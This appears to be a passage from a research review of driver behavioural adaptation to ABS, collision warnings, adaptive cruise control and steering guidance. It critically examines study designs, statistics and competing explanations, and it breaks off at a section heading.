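Drivers are also less likely to adapt to a system they know little about. *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1* (Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues, 2001) summarizes NHTSA's telephone survey, in which 18 percent of drivers did not know whether their car had ABS. Of those who had it, 65 percent had received no instruction on its benefits before using the car. But some owners were overconfident and thought, for example, that ABS let them follow other cars more closely. If only this minority adapts, an average over all drivers will show little change.

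### The Munich taxis

In early tests of anti-lock brakes (ABS), drivers could not adapt to the better brakes by driving faster. They had to drive at a set speed and then brake, Alison Smiley explains in *Auto Safety and Human Adaptation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. With ABS, they stopped sooner on wet roads and kept control of the steering. One German analysis predicted that ABS in every car would cut severe crashes by 10 to 15 percent.

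In *Improved safety through improved technical measures?*, Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994) studied Munich taxis in real traffic to test the risk homeostasis hypothesis that less careful driving would eventually cancel the benefits of ABS. They randomly assigned taxi drivers to cabs with or without ABS and collected accident data from 1981 to 1983. In 1985 and 1986 they recorded acceleration, driving behavior and attitudes.

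Random assignment is this study's main strength. Safety-conscious people are more likely to acquire cars with ABS, so comparing ordinary owners of cars with and without ABS can make the system look better than it is and hide adaptation.

*NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake Systems Research Program Task 5, Part 1* (McGehee, Mazzae and colleagues, 2000) reports that the cab drivers knew which brakes they had but did not know that some of their passengers were rating their driving. The raters, who did not know which cabs had ABS, judged the drivers with ABS to be significantly less cautious.

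Accounts of the crash results differ. According to some, there was no overall difference between the two groups, though they had different types of crashes. According to others, drivers with ABS had slightly more accidents over the same mileage. ABS did not bring the expected improvement in either version, but this does not show that drivers compensated completely, because crash counts vary a lot by chance. A study needs about 1,500 crashes in the group without ABS and 1,350 in the group with it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10 percent reduction at equal mileage. Few taxi fleets are likely to have that many crashes in three years.

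Another weakness is that the researchers measured behavior at least a year after the accident data ended. The careless driving that the raters saw in 1985 may not have occurred in 1981, when the system was new to the drivers.

Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways drivers compensated for ABS. One was driving inattentively because they felt safer, which is risk compensation. Another was overestimating how safe ABS made them in certain conditions. Better instruction might correct that mistake, but it would do little to change the behavior of drivers who understand the system and choose to pay less attention.

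### Oslo taxis and a Canadian test track

Sagberg and colleagues (1997) filmed traffic on the way to Oslo airport and measured the speed, headway, lane choice, lane changes and lane position variability of 213 taxis. They matched these data to questionnaires the drivers filled in at the airport. They expected drivers to compensate more for ABS, which is meant to prevent accidents, than for airbags, which only reduce injuries. Taxis with ABS followed other vehicles more closely, which Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios call a classic example of risk compensation.

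The filming was unobtrusive, so the drivers had no reason to behave differently. But Sagberg and colleagues did not assign drivers to taxis, so drivers who follow closely may have had newer cars or worked for companies that bought ABS. A shorter gap also does not show that the drivers felt safer.

Smiley and Rochford (1991) ran a more controlled experiment on a closed test track in Canada, which Grant and Smiley analyzed further in 1993. Forty of the 80 participants drove with ABS and heard an explanation of its benefits, and half of these also spent 30 minutes practicing emergency stops. The other 40 had standard brakes, and half of them also practiced. Participants who had practiced with ABS drove faster on both wet and dry roads, but those who had only heard the explanation were not significantly faster than drivers with standard brakes.

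This suggests that drivers have to feel ABS work before they drive faster with it. Smiley and Rochford instead attributed the changes mainly to knowing that the car had ABS. Their explanation fits the speed results poorly but the braking results better, since both ABS groups pressed the pedal harder. However, drivers are supposed to press the pedal hard and hold it down when using ABS, so this is not behavioral adaptation in the OECD's sense.

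The participants had just heard about the advantages of their brakes, so they may also have guessed what the researchers expected. In a later NHTSA test-track experiment, drivers again knew they had ABS and had practiced with it, but the researchers told them the study was about normal driving. When a Styrofoam car slid into their path, they pressed the brake pedal no harder than drivers with conventional brakes. That result casts doubt only on the finding about pedal force, because the NHTSA drivers were following another car and had little freedom to choose their speed.

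### Speeds on American roads

NHTSA looked for the same changes on public roads and did not find them. For the license plate study, Mazzae and colleagues measured vehicle speeds from bridges over four Ohio highways with a limit of 65 mph (105 km/h), then used registration records to identify the vehicles with ABS. The 4,530 vehicles with ABS averaged 69.9 mph, compared with 69.5 mph for the 2,934 without it. The researchers reported no significant effect of brake type (p = 0.86).

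The sample is so large that even a difference of 0.4 mph is more than three standard errors from zero when the two averages are compared directly. The difference was no longer significant in an analysis that also included the site, the road surface and the age of the car. Adjusting for age is sensible because newer cars went faster and probably had ABS more often. A separate table for cars above the speed limit gives p values for brake type as low as 0.001, which contradicts the statement in the text that none was significant. The columns may be mislabeled. In any case, the unadjusted 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.6 mph, which rules out a large average increase in speed on these roads.

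Mazzae and colleagues studied individual drivers more closely by lending cars to commuters. During the month without ABS, they removed its fuse and hid the logos and dashboard lights that would have revealed the system. Average speed on the stretches they analyzed was 66.46 mph with ABS and 66.49 mph without. Mean headway was 1.52 seconds with ABS and 1.39 without, the opposite of what compensation would produce, but the difference was not significant and the distance sensors failed in half the cars.

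With only 12 drivers, this study could easily have missed a small effect. Mazzae and colleagues argue that it was sensitive enough because it detected differences between age groups. That is weak evidence that it could detect a small effect, because the younger drivers were 3 to 5 mph faster than the older ones. A better argument is that most drivers' average speeds differed by less than 2 mph between the two months. With so little variation, a study that compares 12 drivers with themselves has a good chance of detecting an average change of about 2 mph.

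The results from Munich, Oslo and Ohio need not conflict. The Munich drivers knew which brakes they had, and taxi drivers spend far more time in city traffic than most people. Nobody told the Ohio commuters that the study was about brakes, and they rarely had to brake hard on long highway trips. Drivers may adapt to ABS only when they know what it does and regularly have something to gain from it. No experiment has yet varied both conditions.

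### ABS in the Iowa Driving Simulator

NHTSA also commissioned a large simulator study of ABS, but it measured emergency braking and steering, not adaptation. McGehee and colleagues wanted to know whether drivers with ABS steer off the road when they try to avoid a crash. They used the Iowa Driving Simulator, which had a moving base and a 190-degree forward view, and fitted it with ABS hardware from a Ford Taurus so that the pedal would vibrate realistically.

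The 120 participants believed they were there to judge the simulator's realism. After each had driven for about 15 minutes on a country road, a Buick pulled out from the right at the only intersection, 2.5 or 3 seconds before the driver would reach it. Eighty drivers had ABS, and half of these had seen a video on how to use it. The other 40 had conventional brakes. Each driver encountered the Buick only once.

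| Outcome | ABS (80 drivers) | Conventional brakes (40 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Hit the Buick | 25 (31%) | 17 (43%) |
| Left the road completely | 4 (5%) | 4 (10%) |
| Left the road with two wheels | 1 (1%) | 5 (13%) |
| Average steering movement to avoid the Buick | 125 degrees | 192 degrees |

Drivers began braking after 1.14 seconds on average with either system. Those with ABS then needed less steering, because their front wheels kept rotating and the car responded to the steering wheel. The difference in collisions was not significant in the first analysis, which used the speed limit, but it was significant (p = 0.03) in a second analysis that used each driver's actual speed. The video made no difference, as 13 of the 40 drivers who had seen it crashed, compared with 12 of the 40 who had not.

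None of this shows whether people drive less carefully because they have ABS. Drivers were told to go either 45 or 55 mph, so they had little freedom to speed up. They had also not yet faced an emergency that would show them what the brakes could do. The simulator recorded each driver's speed approaching the intersection. Comparing these speeds between brake types would have been a modest test of adaptation, but the report compares them only between speed limits.

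The simulator may also have exaggerated how hard people brake. In the simulator, 96 percent of drivers braked hard enough to trigger ABS or lock the wheels, but only about a third did when NHTSA staged the same kind of emergency on a dry test track. People may brake harder in a simulator because they don't feel the car slowing as much as they expect. Anyone who uses a simulator to give drivers experience with ABS should first check that the ABS comes on about as easily as in a real car.

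Simulator evidence on adaptation to ABS is therefore thin. Nobody seems to have used a simulator to mislead drivers about whether they have ABS, which would help separate the effect of belief from that of experience. An experimenter could tell half the drivers that they have ABS and the other half that they do not, then give half of each group a car with ABS and the rest a car without it. Telling drivers that they have ABS when they do not would be dangerous on a real road, but in a simulator the experimenter would only need to explain the deception afterward. By the calculation used earlier for separate groups, detecting a medium effect of belief on speed would take 128 drivers, or 32 in each of the four combinations. The road should include wet curves and slower traffic, where drivers might expect better brakes to help, and the drivers must be free to choose their speed.

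### Other explanations for the crash records

Crash records were one reason to suspect that drivers adapt to ABS. In an analysis that McGehee and colleagues cite, Kahane (1994) found that cars with ABS had 24 percent fewer fatal multi-vehicle crashes on wet roads but 28 percent more fatal crashes in which a single car ran off the road. Faster driving could explain the increase, but so could several other causes that involve no change in everyday driving.

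| Pattern in crash records | Possible cause other than adaptation |
|---|---|
| More cars run off the road | Steering still works under hard braking, so a panicked swerve takes the car off the road |
| More cars roll over | A sharp swerve has more effect when the wheels are not locked |
| Cars with ABS are hit from behind more often than they hit others | They stop sooner than the car behind |
| Older drivers have more accidents with ABS | They may not press the pedal hard enough |

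McGehee and colleagues set out to test the first explanation. They concluded that ABS did not cause drivers to leave the road, and in their study drivers with ABS left it completely at half the rate of drivers without. But only eight drivers did so in total, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from roughly one-eighth to nearly two. That range easily includes an increase of 28 percent, as in Kahane's data. The experiment also involved a straight road and a car at an intersection, whereas many real drivers run off the road on bends or because they are drowsy or drunk.

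Braking on loose gravel is another possible cause. In NHTSA's tests, ABS lengthened stopping distances on gravel by an average of 27 percent, though it shortened them on most other surfaces. Drivers who go onto a gravel shoulder may therefore need more room to stop with ABS than without it.

A British study by the transport research organization TRL found more accidents among older men and women in cars with ABS, even those who knew about the system. The study suggests that younger men may be better able to press the brake hard enough. If so, some people get little benefit from ABS, and so have little to give up by driving less carefully.

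Later crash data also count against adaptation as the main cause. A NHTSA analysis in 2000 found that ABS appeared to reduce both rollovers and run-off-road crashes across all severities. Adaptation should persist or grow as drivers get used to a system, so it does not easily explain why the earlier increase disappeared, but newer hardware might. The Monash University Accident Research Centre notes that studies rarely separate ABS systems by sophistication, and it calls the real-world evidence for ABS "thin and equivocal".

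Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels to stop a car from sliding sideways. Like ABS, it is unnoticeable on most trips, but it seems to reduce nearly every type of accident. If merely having a safeguard made people careless, stability control should have had the same disappointing results as ABS. Adaptation may still contribute to the ABS results, for example if drivers adapt less to stability control because they know less about it, but crash records alone are not enough to determine how much.

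### Forward collision warnings

A forward collision warning sounds an alarm when the car is closing on the vehicle ahead too quickly, typically when time to collision (TTC) falls below a set value. Drivers may hear it fairly often, including when they were about to brake anyway, so they can learn when it sounds and start to rely on it.

The simulator study *Behavioural adaptation and effectiveness of a Forward Collision Warning System* examined both behavioral adaptation and the effect of distraction. Drivers used the warning while doing a mental task at one of two levels of difficulty. They adapted positively when they first received the system, but both this adaptation and the warning's effectiveness depended on the task's difficulty. The researchers concluded that people need some spare attention to process a warning.

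Collision warnings are intended mainly to help distracted drivers, but someone who trusts the warning might take on a more absorbing task, such as a difficult phone call, and then respond to the alarm less well. An experiment that assigns the task can measure only how the task affects the driver's response. To find out whether the warning leads people to take on harder tasks, the experimenter has to let them choose.

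"Positive adaptation" can also refer to two different effects. Drivers have adapted if they start to leave a longer gap so that the alarm will not sound, but braking sooner after it sounds is the warning's direct effect. A study should therefore report headway during ordinary following separately from reaction times to the alarm.

By contrast, Reinmueller and colleagues (2020), whose study Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios summarize, found that drivers using an adaptive collision warning, which adjusts the timing of its alarm, kept shorter time-to-collision (TTC) margins. They may have done so because they waited for the alarm instead of judging for themselves when to brake.

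An invented example shows what waiting costs. A driver at 100 km/h approaches a car doing 70 km/h, so the closing speed is 30 km/h, or 8.3 m/s. Without a warning, the driver starts braking at a TTC of 5 seconds, when the gap is 42 m. With a warning set to sound at 3 seconds, the driver waits for it and takes another second to respond, by which time the gap is 17 m. The braking needed to avoid a collision is the closing speed squared, divided by twice the gap:

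- without the warning, 8.3² / (2 × 42) = 0.8 m/s²
- waiting for the warning, 8.3² / (2 × 17) = 2.0 m/s²

Even the second figure is far from an emergency stop, so a shorter margin does not necessarily mean a crash. The danger arises if the alarm fails to sound, because a driver who has waited for it has less time left to brake. To detect this habit, an experimenter can plot the TTC at which drivers begin to brake. If the values cluster just below the alarm's threshold, drivers are probably waiting for it. The experimenter can then silence the alarm on a single approach late in the session to see whether they brake without it.

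In the distraction study, drivers showed no negative or carryover effects when researchers switched the warning off, but they had used the system only briefly. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios interviewed an Australian driver who had got used to the alarm of a rear parking sensor and warned that driving a car without it could cause trouble. Parking is a different task, and an interview does not measure performance, but this driver had relied on the alarm for much longer than a simulator session lasts.

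Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes if the driver does not. Like ABS, it may go a very long time without acting, which makes adaptation hard to study realistically. If the one near-emergency among the Ohio commuters is at all typical, a person with their commute would have about one a year. A one-hour simulator session in which the system prevents three crashes would give that person as much reason to trust it as about three years of commuting. Experimenters should therefore report how often the system acted, and include a group who know they have it but never see it work.

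## Measuring speed and following distance with cruise control and steering support

Drivers have far more opportunity to adapt to adaptive cruise control (ACC) than to anti-lock brakes, but adaptation to ACC is harder to measure. A shorter headway with ACC may reflect the setting the experimenter chose rather than a change in the driver's behavior.

In one experiment in the meta-analysis by Dragutinovic and colleagues, mean headway was shorter with ACC than without it by 1.1, 1.3, 1.7 and 3.0 seconds in four groups of drivers. These differences depend on the ACC setting, which was 1.5 seconds. Without ACC, the groups had kept headways of about 2.6, 2.8, 3.2 and 4.5 seconds. If the ACC had held 3 seconds instead, two of the four groups would have appeared to follow at a safer distance with it than without it. Dragutinovic and colleagues warn that experimenters had fixed most of the ACC headways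 in their sample in advance.

The result also depends on traffic speed. *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (2026) compares human drivers with commercial ACC systems. The ACC systems kept a nearly constant time headway across the observed speeds, but above a critical speed, human drivers left more space than a constant headway would require. If an experimenter sets ACC to the headway people keep in slow traffic, it may therefore follow more closely than they do on a fast road, even though the drivers' own behavior has not changed.

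This error can also make a system look better than it is. If drivers follow at 0.9 seconds when driving manually and the shortest ACC setting is 1 second, everyone who switches the system on will follow at a greater distance, including those who pick the shortest setting because they like to tailgate.

### Measures that the driver still controls

The simplest remedy is to let drivers choose the headway setting and record their choice. *A toolbox for automated driving on the STISIM driving simulator* (Eriksson, de Winter and Stanton, 2018) describes free software that makes this possible on a widely used simulator. Drivers can change the set speed in steps of 5 km/h and choose a headway of 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds. The experimenter can then compare each driver's choice with the headway that driver keeps when driving manually on the same road. With only three options, a driver who prefers 1.2 seconds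 must choose 1 or 1.5, so small differences between chosen and manual headways mean little. If most drivers pick the shortest option, some may have wanted a shorter one.

Set speed is likewise a better measure of a driver's intended speed than average speed is. A driver who aims for 120 km/h by hand may slow down on hills or while reading signs, and average 117. ACC set to 120 km/h will average 120 on an empty road. The average rises by 3 km/h even though the driver's intended speed hasn't changed.

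In *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue, 2025), 29 people could switch ACC on and off as they liked during six drives of about eight minutes. They used it less in complex traffic, which supports the earlier warning against comparing periods with ACC on and off. ACC use affected how well they kept to the speed limits, but drivers could have broken a limit either by choice or by forgetting to adjust the system. At roadworks, a voice announced a limit of 70 km/h, and drivers had to lower the set speed themselves with buttons on the steering wheel. A record of button presses would help distinguish forgetting from deliberate speeding. The simulated system also ignored the brake pedal while ACC was on, unlike the cars people are used to, which may have changed when they were willing to use it.

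Drivers using ACC still choose when to overtake, so overtaking is another useful measure. *The effects of adaptive cruise control (ACC) headway time on young-experienced drivers' overtaking tendency* (2022) reports two experiments in which people drove manually and with ACC at two headways. In each 10- to 12-minute drive, they had six chances to pass a car travelling between 3 km/h slower and 6 km/h faster than them. They tended to overtake more often when driving manually than with ACC. In the first experiment, they also overtook more with ACC at a 1-second headway than at a 3-second headway.

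Less overtaking is probably good for safety, but drivers may be overtaking less because passing takes longer from farther back, rather than because they have become more patient. At 100 km/h, a car with a 3-second headway is 56 m farther behind than one with a 1-second headway, and a driver who passes with a speed advantage of 20 km/h needs 10 seconds to make up that distance. An experimenter could test this explanation by including manual drives in which people have to start from the same distances.

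Drivers also decide when to signal to overtake, but different measures of that moment can lead to different conclusions. In *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation on drivers' lane changing behaviour*, people signaled at an average headway of 2.98 seconds with partial automation and 3.29 seconds with conditional automation, a significant difference. But time to collision (TTC) at that moment was about 10 or 11 seconds in both cases and in manual driving. Headway alone might suggest that partial automation made drivers bolder, but TTC showed no such effect.

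Minimum headway still depends partly on the ACC setting. It can fall below the setting when another car cuts in or the driver overrides the system, and these cases may reflect the driver's behavior. But anyone who follows a car with ACC set to 1 second will have a minimum of about 1 second or less, however cautious they are. A study should therefore report how often headway fell below the setting, and why. After the automation ends, the driver controls headway again, although having used the automation may still affect it.

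### Higher speeds on a simulated highway

Later researchers often cite the experiment in Hoedemaeker and Brookhuis's *Behavioural adaptation to driving with an adaptive cruise control (ACC)* (1998) as evidence of harmful adaptation. The two researchers used a questionnaire to sort drivers into four groups, based on whether the drivers liked to go fast and whether they could ignore distractions. The 38 participants were aged 25 to 60 and had held a license for more than three years. They drove the same highway route in a fixed-base simulator with and without ACC.

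Unlike most systems of its time, this ACC could bring the car to a complete stop in any situation. Drivers experienced headways of 1 second, 1.5 seconds and their own preferred length. They could override some versions but not others.

With ACC, average speed rose by 8 km/h, minimum headway shrank and drivers braked harder. *Driving with intelligent vehicles* (Hoedemaeker, 2000), an overview of the same research, adds that drivers spent more time in the left lane and swayed more within their lane. Nobody crashed, and drivers merged more efficiently and reported less effort. Most liked the system.

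The shorter minimum headway is weak evidence of adaptation. According to Hoedemaeker, it fell much more among people who normally drove slowly than among fast drivers. A fixed headway setting would produce this pattern because it shortens long gaps the most. The mean headways discussed above, from the same experiment, also fit this explanation. They fell by 1.1 and 1.3 seconds in the two groups of fast drivers and by 1.7 and 3.0 seconds in the two groups of slow drivers.

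The other changes are harder to attribute to the software. ACC does not steer, so time in the left lane and swaying both depended on the driver. The steadiness of ACC may explain part of the speed increase, but 8 km/h is a large difference to account for this way. Drivers may also have moved left so that the ACC would not slow them down behind other cars. That would still be behavioral adaptation, but not necessarily risk compensation.

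Hoedemaeker and Brookhuis concluded that driving style made little difference to these adaptations. The later overview includes the differences in minimum headway, along with a finding that slow drivers increased their braking force more than fast drivers in an emergency stop with ACC. In both accounts, drivers of every style went faster.

Hoedemaeker then tested 30 drivers in two groups on a highway and a rural road, using an ACC with adjustable headway. This time average speed was practically unchanged, at 0.11 km/h lower with ACC, so measuring speed alone would have missed the most dangerous result, which involved overtaking on the rural road. Drivers accepted smaller gaps in the oncoming traffic when they overtook, and some forgot to override the ACC, which detected an oncoming car and began to brake while they were in the opposite lane.

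These drivers regularly chose headways longer than 1.2 seconds when they could. Yet Hoedemaeker also found that people readily accepted systems that imposed headways of 0.6 to 1 second. Asking people whether they like a setting therefore doesn't reliably show which one they would choose.

### What nine experiments add up to

Dragutinovic and colleagues combined Hoedemaeker's two experiments with seven others: two by Hogema and colleagues, two by Nilsson and Nåbo, and one each by teams led by Stanton, Brook-Carter and Törnros. Early researchers often called adaptive cruise control "intelligent cruise control".

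| Experiment | Drivers | System | Change in mean speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hogema and colleagues, 1994 | 12 | Intelligent cruise control | −3.85 |
| Hogema and Janssen, 1996 | 12 | Intelligent cruise control | −3.68 |
| Nilsson and Nåbo, 1996, first comparison | 20 | Information only | −1.50 |
| Nilsson and Nåbo, 1996, second comparison | 20 | Automatic control | +0.90 |
| Stanton and colleagues, 1997 | 12 | ACC | 0.00 |
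| Hoedemaeker, first experiment | 38 | ACC that can stop completely | +8.00 |
| Hoedemaeker, second experiment | 30 | ACC | −0.11 |
| Brook-Carter and colleagues, 2002 | 32 | Stop-and-go ACC | +1.00 |
| Törnros and colleagues, 2002 | 24 | ACC | +0.10 |

The nine changes average +0.1 km/h. This suggests that ACC has no effect on speed, but the experiments vary so much that the 95 percent confidence interval for the mean runs from about −2.6 to +2.8 km/h. An increase near the top of that range would matter, since Dragutinovic and colleagues cite an estimate that each additional 1 km/h is associated with 3 percent more accidents.

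The mean also depends heavily on Hoedemaeker's first experiment, without which it is (0.86 − 8.00) / 8 = −0.9 km/h. Dragutinovic and colleagues weighted every experiment equally, partly because the original reports lacked the statistics needed for a better method. Weighting the experiments by their number of drivers raises the mean to +1.2 km/h, or to −0.4 km/h without Hoedemaeker's first experiment. The evidence therefore does not show whether the average effect is an increase or a decrease in speed.

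Two further problems make the interval look more precise than it is. Dragutinovic and colleagues recorded an effect of zero for results reported only as not significant, which tends to pull the mean toward zero. They also list 30 people for the study by Nilsson and Nåbo but 20 for each of its two comparisons, so at least 10 people must appear in both, probably as a shared control group. The two results are therefore not independent.

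Dragutinovic and colleagues reported two clusters of results: four experiments in which speed increased, by an average of 2.5 km/h, and four in which it decreased, by an average of 2.3 km/h. But sorting any set of scattered numbers by sign will produce two such groups. If the true average effect were zero and the results varied as much as these do, the increases and decreases would each average about 2.8 km/h. The split also puts two nearly identical results, −0.11 and +0.10 km/h, in opposite clusters.

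### Do more capable systems make people drive faster?

Dragutinovic and colleagues argue that drivers speed up more when the system takes over more of the driving. The three systems they classify as more capable than ordinary ACC had the three largest increases in speed. Two of these could stop the car, and the third was Nilsson and Nåbo's automatic system.

If capability made no difference, three experiments picked in advance would have a 1 in 84 chance of ranking as the top three, because there are 84 ways to choose three experiments from nine. That would be fairly strong evidence, but Dragutinovic and colleagues developed this explanation after seeing the results. Their classification is also debatable. Nilsson and Nåbo's automatic system did more than the information-only version, but it is not clear that it did more than the other ACC systems in the table. If only the two systems that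 could stop the car count as more capable, the chance is 1 in 36, and one of those two increases was just 1 km/h.

The evidence that less capable systems slow people down is no better. It comes mostly from two 12-driver experiments by the same research institute. In *Effects of Intelligent Cruise Control on driving behaviour*, Hogema and Janssen (1996) found that speed and headway varied less with the system on. They explain that the system could brake only moderately. Such a system may need to slow down earlier than a human driver would, which would lower the average speed without any change in the driver's behavior.

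Hoedemaeker's two experiments offer the closest comparison because both used the same university's simulator. Speed rose by 8 km/h with adaptive cruise control (ACC) that could bring the car to a complete stop, and did not change with ACC that could not. However, the experiments also differed in their roads, drivers and headway settings, any of which could explain the different results.

A better test would give the same people two ACC systems that differ only in how hard they can brake. One might be limited to 3 m/s² while the other could make an emergency stop. The experimenter would explain and demonstrate both, then have participants drive with each in traffic that never requires braking harder than 3 m/s². Both systems would behave identically in that traffic, so any difference in set speed would come from drivers' beliefs about them. By the earlier calculation, 34 drivers would be enough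 to detect a medium effect.

### An experiment with no harmful adaptation

Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues obtained a more reassuring result in *Driver's behavioral adaptation to Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC)* (2014). They recruited people who already used ACC and matched them with drivers who did not. Each participant drove in a simulator with and without ACC. With ACC, speed was slightly but not significantly lower, and headways were safer. Headway improved more among the experienced users. The researchers concluded that ACC caused no negative adaptation in speed or headway.

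The headway result has the same weakness as Hoedemaeker and Brookhuis's, but here the weakness favors the system. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues acknowledge that the shortest headway the ACC allows seems to affect how much safety improves. If that minimum is longer than the headway drivers keep without ACC, headway has to increase when they use it.

They think the users' experience probably explains their larger improvement. Experienced users may have learned to choose longer settings. But they may also have followed more closely when driving manually, which would have left them more room to improve. Comparing the chosen settings and the manual headways separately would show which. Experience was also not randomly assigned, and people who buy a car with ACC may differ from those who don't.

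The speed result is more informative, because it is the opposite of what Hoedemaeker and Brookhuis found. The researchers mention the speed of surrounding traffic as another important influence, which might help reconcile the two studies, since drivers can only use ACC to go faster if the traffic leaves them room. The null result applies only while the system is working. Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, observed negative adaptation when the ACC failed.

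### Faster driving with steering guidance

Systems that only steer allow a cleaner test of speed because the driver still controls it. In the 2017 experiment introduced earlier, Melman and colleagues had 24 people drive a 1.8 m wide car down a winding 2.2 m wide lane. Cones marked both edges, leaving 20 cm on either side of the car. The researchers asked people to drive normally and hit as few cones as possible, and gave no advice on speed. Each person drove 13.9 km without guidance and with three kinds of steering guidance, in a balanced order, after practicing with each kind.

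The basic version guided the steering wheel continuously. It predicted where the car would be 0.7 seconds later and applied a turning force, or torque, to bring it back toward the center of the lane:

T = 2 × (0.9e + 0.08h)

T is the torque in newton meters (Nm), e is the predicted distance from the lane center in meters, and h is the predicted error in the car's direction in degrees. If the car will be pointing the right way but 20 cm off center, the torque is 2 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.36 Nm, which a driver can easily resist.

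The article gives the values 0.9 and 0.08 the other way around, apparently by mistake. One of the redesigned versions, which responded only to the predicted distance from the center, was active for about 16 percent of the time. It produced an average torque of 0.06 Nm over the whole drive, or 0.06 / 0.16 = 0.38 Nm while active. With a value of 0.08, an error of 20 cm would have produced just 0.03 Nm.

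The two redesigns were meant to keep people from speeding. The first works like continuous guidance up to 125 km/h, then fades to zero at 130 km/h, so a driver can still go faster but without steering support. Between those speeds, the system multiplies the torque by (130 − v) / 5, where v is the speed in km/h. At 127 km/h, the 0.36 Nm in the example becomes 0.36 × 0.6 = 0.22 Nm.

The second redesign acts only near the lane edge. When it predicts that the car will be at least 20 cm off center, which on this road meant hitting a cone, it steers the car back until the predicted distance from center is less than 10 cm. Many commercial lane keeping systems work similarly.

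| Guidance | Mean speed (km/h) | Time above 125 km/h | Time outside the lane | Median time to lane crossing (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 105.7 | 9.8% | 7.2% | 1.32 |
| Continuous | 113.3 | 23.8% | 3.4% | 1.89 |
| Fades at high speed | 106.4 | 5.3% | 3.3% | 2.09 |
| Acts near the lane edge | 108.3 | 13.4% | 3.9% | 1.36 |

People drove significantly faster with continuous guidance than without it, by more than 7 km/h. Neither redesign raised speed significantly, and both kept the car in its lane about as well as continuous guidance did.

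Drivers with continuous guidance drove faster but still had more time before they would cross the lane edge, 1.89 seconds compared with 1.32 without it. The fading version, which provided nearly the same help without the speeding, increased this margin by 0.77 seconds, compared with 0.57 for continuous guidance. Drivers with continuous guidance therefore seem to have lost roughly a quarter of the possible gain by driving faster, though this estimate is uncertain because the difference between the two versions was not significant (p = 0.07).

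Extra speed can still be dangerous even with a bigger margin. Melman and colleagues ended the route with a sharp curve that a car could take at no more than about 125 km/h. The two largest errors in that curve, 1.4 m and 0.6 m off center, were both made by people using continuous guidance. The four conditions did not differ significantly overall in the curve, so these cases only illustrate the danger of speeding up with a system that cannot handle every bend.

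Melman and colleagues suggest that drivers sped up because the guidance made them feel less at risk. They measured workload but not how much risk drivers felt, so the experiment shows behavioral adaptation but does not establish risk compensation. Reported workload fell from 48 to 33 out of 100 with continuous guidance, and drivers may have used the spare capacity to go faster.

The rate of steering reversals best explained speed in the lane-width experiment by Melman and colleagues, but it explains the results with guidance less well. If drivers sped up until they were steering as busily as before, the rate should have returned to its manual level of 0.73 reversals per second, yet it was only 0.51 with continuous guidance. Either drivers compensated only in part, or the reversal rate measures something different when a motor assists the steering.

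### How well the redesigns work

With the fading version, 14 of the 24 drivers stayed below 125 km/h throughout the test drive, so they never felt it fade and it was identical to continuous guidance for them. Even so, 18 of the 24 drove more slowly with it than with continuous guidance. Expecting the guidance to fade affected their speed more than the fading itself. All the drivers had learned to expect it during practice, when Melman and colleagues made sure that they exceeded 130 km/h at least once.

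That practice may also have influenced the results because showing drivers that the system withdraws its help at 130 km/h hints at how fast the researchers think they should go. To check this, an experimenter could tell a second group that their continuous guidance is designed for speeds up to 125 km/h but let it keep working above that. If this group also slows down, the hint is enough to produce the effect; otherwise, the threatened loss of help is probably the cause.

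The evidence is weaker for the version that acts near the lane edge, and it is too early to conclude that this design prevents speeding. Drivers were 2.6 km/h faster with it than without guidance, and they were not significantly slower than with continuous guidance. With only 24 drivers, the experiment could easily have missed a medium effect, especially after Melman and colleagues corrected for testing six pairs of conditions. The design also reduced workload less than continuous guidance did, probably because drivers received no help 84 percent of the time.

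The main advantage of steering guidance that acts only when a car is predicted to stray too far from center may be that drivers rely on it less than on continuous guidance. Melman and colleagues adapted this kind of guidance from an experiment by Petermeijer and colleagues (2015), in which 32 people drove at a fixed 100 km/h on a road 3.6 m wide. The experiment compared two forms of continuous guidance, one twice as strong as the other, with two forms that acted only when the car's predicted position was more than 50 cm off center. Near the end of each drive, the guidance shut down without warning 41 m before a curve.

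While the guidance was working, the strong continuous version kept drivers closest to the center of the lane. In a similar curve earlier in the drive, their largest error averaged 27 cm, compared with 44 cm for people steering by hand. After the shutdown, it averaged 68 cm, compared with 46 cm by hand. With the two versions that acted near the edge, the errors after the shutdown were 46 and 48 cm, about the same as without guidance. Most drivers could not tell that these systems had stopped, because they had rarely needed them.

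Petermeijer's experiment could not show whether guidance leads drivers to speed up, because the simulator controlled the speed. Studies of this kind can therefore make guidance look safer than it would be if drivers were free to go faster. Melman and colleagues let drivers choose their speed but did not test a sudden failure. Neither experiment shows how drivers would cope if continuous guidance led them to speed up and then failed.

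The speed increase may also depend on the road. Mars and colleagues (2014) compared 12 people who had continuous guidance with 12 who did not and found no significant difference in speed. If speeds varied about as much as in the 2017 experiment, a study of that size had only slightly more than a one-in-four chance of detecting an increase of 7 or 8 km/h. But the study also lacked Melman's narrow lane and the red dots that appeared on the screen whenever a driver hit a cone. These made the benefit of guidance obvious and may have encouraged people to use it to go faster. In an ordinary lane, drivers seldom come close to the edge, so they may notice less benefit and have less reason to speed up.

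## Measuring attention and secondary tasks

A driver who keeps the same speed and headway with an assistance system may still have adapted to it by watching the road less. Researchers often use secondary tasks to look for this, but they use them in two ways that are easy to confuse.

An assigned task is one that the experimenter tells drivers to do whenever they have time, such as searching for items on a screen. The number of correct answers measures their spare capacity. A freely available task, such as watching a film on a dashboard screen, is optional, so the time drivers spend on it measures what they choose to do. Only a freely available task shows directly that drivers are supervising the system less closely, because drivers who answer more questions in an assigned task when using ACC are just following the experimenter's instructions.

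The same increase in activity can therefore be good or bad. De Winter, Happee and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload*, treat a high score on an assigned task as a sign of low workload. They treat reading or sleeping at the wheel as a sign of poor situation awareness, meaning the driver does not know what is happening around the car.

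### Recording glances, reactions and workload

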